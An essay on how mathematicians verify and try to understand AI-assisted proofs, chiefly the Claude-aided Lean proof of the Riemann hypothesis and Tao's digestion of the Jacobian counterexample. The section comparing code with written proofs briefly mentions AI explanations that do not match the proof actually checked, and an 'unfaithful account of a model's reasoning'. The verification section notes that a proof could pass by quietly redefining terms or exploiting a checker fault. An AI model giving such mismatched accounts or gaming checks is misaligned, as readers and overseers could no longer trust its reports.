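Tao uses the word "digestion" for the work of making a correct result understandable and usable. One day after the announcement, he posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. In it, he rewrote other mathematicians' geometric explanation of the example using less specialised tools.

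The idea is to multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one:

(as + bt)(cs² + dst + et²) = a cubic expression in s and t

Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear expression, with the other two multiplying to give the quadratic. Three different starting pairs therefore give the same cubic, so the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair was used.

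But someone who already knows the pair can follow it when the cubic changes slightly, because each of the three factors also changes only slightly and it stays clear which one was on its own. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

Two conditions turn this idea into a map with three free numbers on each side. The first, a²e − abd + cb² = 1, ensures that the linear expression isn't also a factor of the quadratic, and rules out doubling one expression and halving the other to get the same product. The second, ad + bc = 1, fixes one coefficient of the cubic.

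In Tao's coordinates, the three points that seemed to collide by accident are the three ways of splitting one cubic, s²t − t³/4.

| Point (x, y, z) | Linear expression | Quadratic expression |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

Tao confirmed one part of the argument by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The two conditions describe a curved three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space, and the argument works only if polynomial formulas can flatten this surface into ordinary three-dimensional space. When a isn't zero, one can solve the conditions for d and e, but this means dividing by a. When a is zero, the conditions become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1, and this piece fits neatly with the rest.

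The digestion explains the solution but not how Fable found it. Mathematicians can still reuse it by asking which other products behave in the same way. *Jacobian Conjecture*, another attempt at an explanation, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula but not their coefficients. Tao's account also produces the coefficients.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

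Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard smooth estimate of this count is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error of this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so all these zeros lie on one line.

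On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its extension to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of code, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code had almost no comments. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

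The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A new proof can cite any of these theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, and whether or not anyone has read them.

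### What each check establishes

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Volunteers answered all four within about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

| Question | How people answered it | What a failure would have meant |
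|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already examined Mathlib's definition | The code proves something else |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | The proof is broken or incomplete |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two programs compared the statements | Someone has changed a definition |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers went through it | The proof exploits a fault in Lean |

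The first question needs human judgement because a computer can't tell what mathematicians mean. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the exception for the negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero there. If the exceptions had accidentally covered every number, the statement would be true but worthless. People can read a statement this short, but not 17 million lines.

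The third question matters because a proof can use the right words with different meanings. If a file deep in the code redefined the zeta function as something simpler, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could be easy to prove. So the volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

For the fourth question, the volunteers checked whether Lean itself had made a mistake. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists checkers written separately from Lean's own. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Older versions of two checkers could not process one of the definitions, but none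 found an error. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, whereas a proof with a missing step would have needed an extra axiom.

Together these checks leave very little room for doubt, but none of them explains why the result is true. A much simpler theorem illustrates this. If you add up consecutive odd numbers starting from 1, the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A formal proof can start from 1 = 1² and use n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² to get from each square to the next. A kernel would check the algebra and accept the proof.

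A picture shows why the theorem is true. A square with n dots on each side becomes the next larger square when an L-shaped border is added along two sides, and the border needs 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can try the same idea on a cube, where the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small blocks, and find that the running totals are cubes. Knowing only the kernel's verdict on the first theorem wouldn't give them the idea for the second.

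*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the situation after the Riemann checks: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### The 250,000 pages and the 76,000 lines

Many reports said that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, a figure that Alpöge called a joke a few days after his note. In the note, he had mentioned a document of that length and said that he would not publish it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his explanation: "I find big number extremely hilarious." It gives the real length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. A Taiwanese report, *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026), says that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour and that the result was unaffected.

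The code was enormous, but much of it turned out to be unnecessary too. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It is on GitHub as lsernau's *grh-lean*. Rubinstein tested it the next day, and six checkers confirmed that it proves exactly the same statements.

| Version | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17 million |
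| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 |

Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove at most about 8 per cent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The original proof used nearly all of its lines, so Sernau's team had to rewrite it, finding much shorter ways to prove the same results.

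The volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the original's 17 million lines. The rest built up tools from established areas of mathematics that Mathlib didn't yet contain. The compact edition, including its tools, is far shorter than the original's final argument alone, which ran to more than a million lines.

The 76,000 lines are still hard for a person to read. The compact edition aims only for the fewest lines. The readable one is about four times as long because of its clearer structure, and it adds documentation and a reader's guide. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, argues that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter relative to a library of concepts people already share. That is probably true of a cut from 17 million lines to 300,000, but the two new editions suggest that it stops being true at some point,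 since a very short proof may leave out what a reader needs.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a paper of under 1,300 pages. The estimate assumes that the original corresponded to 250,000 pages, a figure that comes from the joke. With Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation would give about 300.

### How much of the argument people have understood

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has drawn a map of the proof, linked to the original code. The map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages:

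1. Add up certain weights for the primes and their powers, and subtract the total one would expect. The proof shows that combinations of such sums stay below a limit close to the square root of x, throughout long stretches of numbers. One such stretch might run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are stretches like this as far out as one likes.
2. Suppose the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line. The sums would then have to exceed the limit somewhere in those stretches. Since they don't, there is no such zero.
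3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side. With none on the right, there can be none on the left.

Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The first is harder, because the proof has to show that the limit holds. Alpöge's note traces the method back to one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov used polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The number of links grows like the square root of the number of terms in the sum, so a sum over the first million numbers would need about a thousand links.

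This outline explains why the limit implies the hypothesis, but not why a thousand theta lifts should produce the limit, which is what a number theorist would most want to know.

Rubinstein's guide to the proof had the same gap. In its second draft, which was dated 22 November and ran to 265 pages, Rubinstein tried to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The draft showed how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality, but it only reduced the inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proved outright. Rubinstein wrote the draft with Claude, Codex and Gemini, as an aid to studying the proof, and has since added a 45-page outline of the shortened version.

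McBurnett, who was following these efforts in late November, also mentions a 73-page account that Claude drafted under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. The account lists the steps taken on trust. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Axiom's extension is the best evidence so far that others can reuse the proof's method. It is weaker evidence that people understand the method, because many of those working on the proof were relying on AI to do the work.

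### From a first proof to a textbook

In August, three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a major result could get a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. He argues that solving a problem involves five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the textbooks. The table applies these stages to the two results.

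| Stage | Jacobian counterexample | Riemann hypothesis, end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Done by 20 July | Done by 20 November |
| Verification | Same day | Next day |
| Explanation | Mostly done by 21 July | Drafts with gaps |
| Acceptance by mathematicians | Begun, with many follow-up papers | Accepted as true, but not absorbed |
| Textbook form | Still to come | Still to come |

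Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. In this stage, mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", state it as generally as they should, and connect it with other results. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so proofs could accumulate faster than people can absorb them.

Tao described AI's record on the third stage as "decidedly mixed". The spelling and formatting are nearly perfect, but the writing often covers trivial points at length and the new ideas too briefly. It also tends not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. Better writing might not solve this, since a text can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step often leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao recalls learning how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through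 his difficult papers.

The essay also contains some evidence in AI's favour. In the second round of a project called First Proof, experts judged solutions to ten unpublished research problems on correctness and quality of writing. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that was nearly flawless or needed only minor revisions. The mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AI would explain something as unfamiliar as the Riemann proof.

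On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked the proof and two other AI-assisted results by how well digested they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The best digested was a result about idealised fluids, which had a paper written for people to read. The second was a result about real fluids, whose paper a person could follow but which needed proper rewriting. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but thought it would help that mathematicians could talk to a human author.

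### When the code and the written proof differ

An AI company can also publish a readable paper alongside the Lean code. Together they provide both certainty and understanding only if they contain the same argument.

OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Torres (2026) summarises their argument in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may produce a different proof of the same theorem, so a successful check does not show that the written proof is correct.

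Suppose an author explains the theorem about odd numbers with the picture but miscounts the dots in the border, while the Lean file uses the algebra. Lean would accept the file, and the theorem would be true, but readers might learn the mistake from the explanation. An unfaithful account of a model's reasoning has a similar effect. In both cases, a correct answer makes an explanation seem right even though the answer was reached another way.

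Because of the mismatch, the Lean check doesn't confirm OpenAI's written argument, though the argument may still be correct. Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this problem by having no written version. The guides to it could bring the problem back, since AI models drafted some of them. Linking each step to the code, as Naskręcki's map does, helps readers check that an explanation matches the proof, but someone still has to follow the links and compare the two.

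### Whether a proof must give insight

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a real solution to a mathematical problem needs a proof that is both logical and intelligible (*After Math*, 2026). A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible, and in their view a proof that exists only as code gives an answer but not a real solution.

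In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede applied this to Alpöge's result. "Empty" is too strong. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that needed only the parts now proved became theorems on 20 November, and mathematicians can rely on them without knowing why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede themselves had called OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes a genuine and important contribution because it provided certainty.

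Their case is stronger as a claim about what mathematicians want. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". By that standard, Alpöge had delivered certitude without understanding, though the result can still be called a proof.

Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, puts reliability first. He values mathematics for its consistency and for the support it gives to science and civilisation. His career helps explain why. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but the proof was very hard to check. He then led a project to formalise it, which took about 20 years of work in total and ran to about 500,000 lines.

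A rival attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis showed why reliability matters. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and in ordinary mathematical language. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems. According to McBurnett, around ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The proof depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. The draft was easier for a person to follow than Alpöge's code, but it didn't prove the theorem.

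De Toffoli and Duede accept that this is a serious danger. They cite William Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes, in which a major insight came with incomplete proofs. Critics complained that this held up further work, because other mathematicians could neither rely on the result nor get much credit for filling in the details. The two sides therefore agree more than their slogans suggest, and differ mainly over which half of a proof mathematicians need more.

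### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, a result known as the four-colour theorem. They showed that any map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. The computer then checked that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map needing five colours.

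In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning go through all of it and see that it was right. People had to trust that a machine had worked correctly, much as they trust an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had to change what they meant by "proof", because mathematics would then rest partly on this kind of evidence.

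Lean removes much of the worry about trusting computer proofs. Appel and Haken used programs written for one task, whereas many people have examined Lean's kernel, and independent checkers agree with it. Mathematicians have since formalised the four-colour theorem. They still have to trust computers, but several separate programs are very unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The Riemann proof made the worry about surveying worse in one way. People devised the strategy for the four-colour theorem and could explain it, and they used the computer only to check the cases. Alpöge guided the early stages of the Riemann proof, but Claude supplied much of the later argument, so other mathematicians have had to recover the strategy from the code.

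The Riemann proof may still turn out to be easier to understand than the proof of the four-colour theorem. In the 1990s four mathematicians cut the list of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, but a computer still had to check them. For some theorems, a long list of cases may be the only reason available, just as some endgame wins may have no short explanation. But the Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, and most of its tools come from theories that specialists already know.

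### Who does the digesting

Several people therefore expect mathematicians to extract the ideas. Alpöge predicts that the argument will become massively simpler and plans to write it up properly. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years. Letovsky suggests that any proof an AI finds may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand, and that AI could search for them. Sernau's rewriting supports the first suggestion as far as length goes. There is less support so far for the idea that a search will find the most insightful version, because a computer can't measure insight the way it can count lines.

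Max Weinreich, a mathematician who opposes all use of AI in the field, objects to this kind of digestion. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. If AI both finds the proofs and explains them, people only pass them along. Weinreich compares them to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game but learns nothing from it.

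The essay uses Tao's post about the Jacobian counterexample as an illustration and calls it a report of AI-generated thoughts. This overstates what Tao disclosed. He said he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. He also chose to work in the language of analysis because of his own background, and said which step he still couldn't explain.

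The comparison with the novice fits some of the Riemann guides better, since AI models wrote much of their text. But readers can still learn from these guides. Rubinstein listed the thirteen statements that his draft had not proved, so other mathematicians know where to start. It will hardly matter who drafted the guide if one of them proves the main inequality at a blackboard, without the code, and answers questions about each step.
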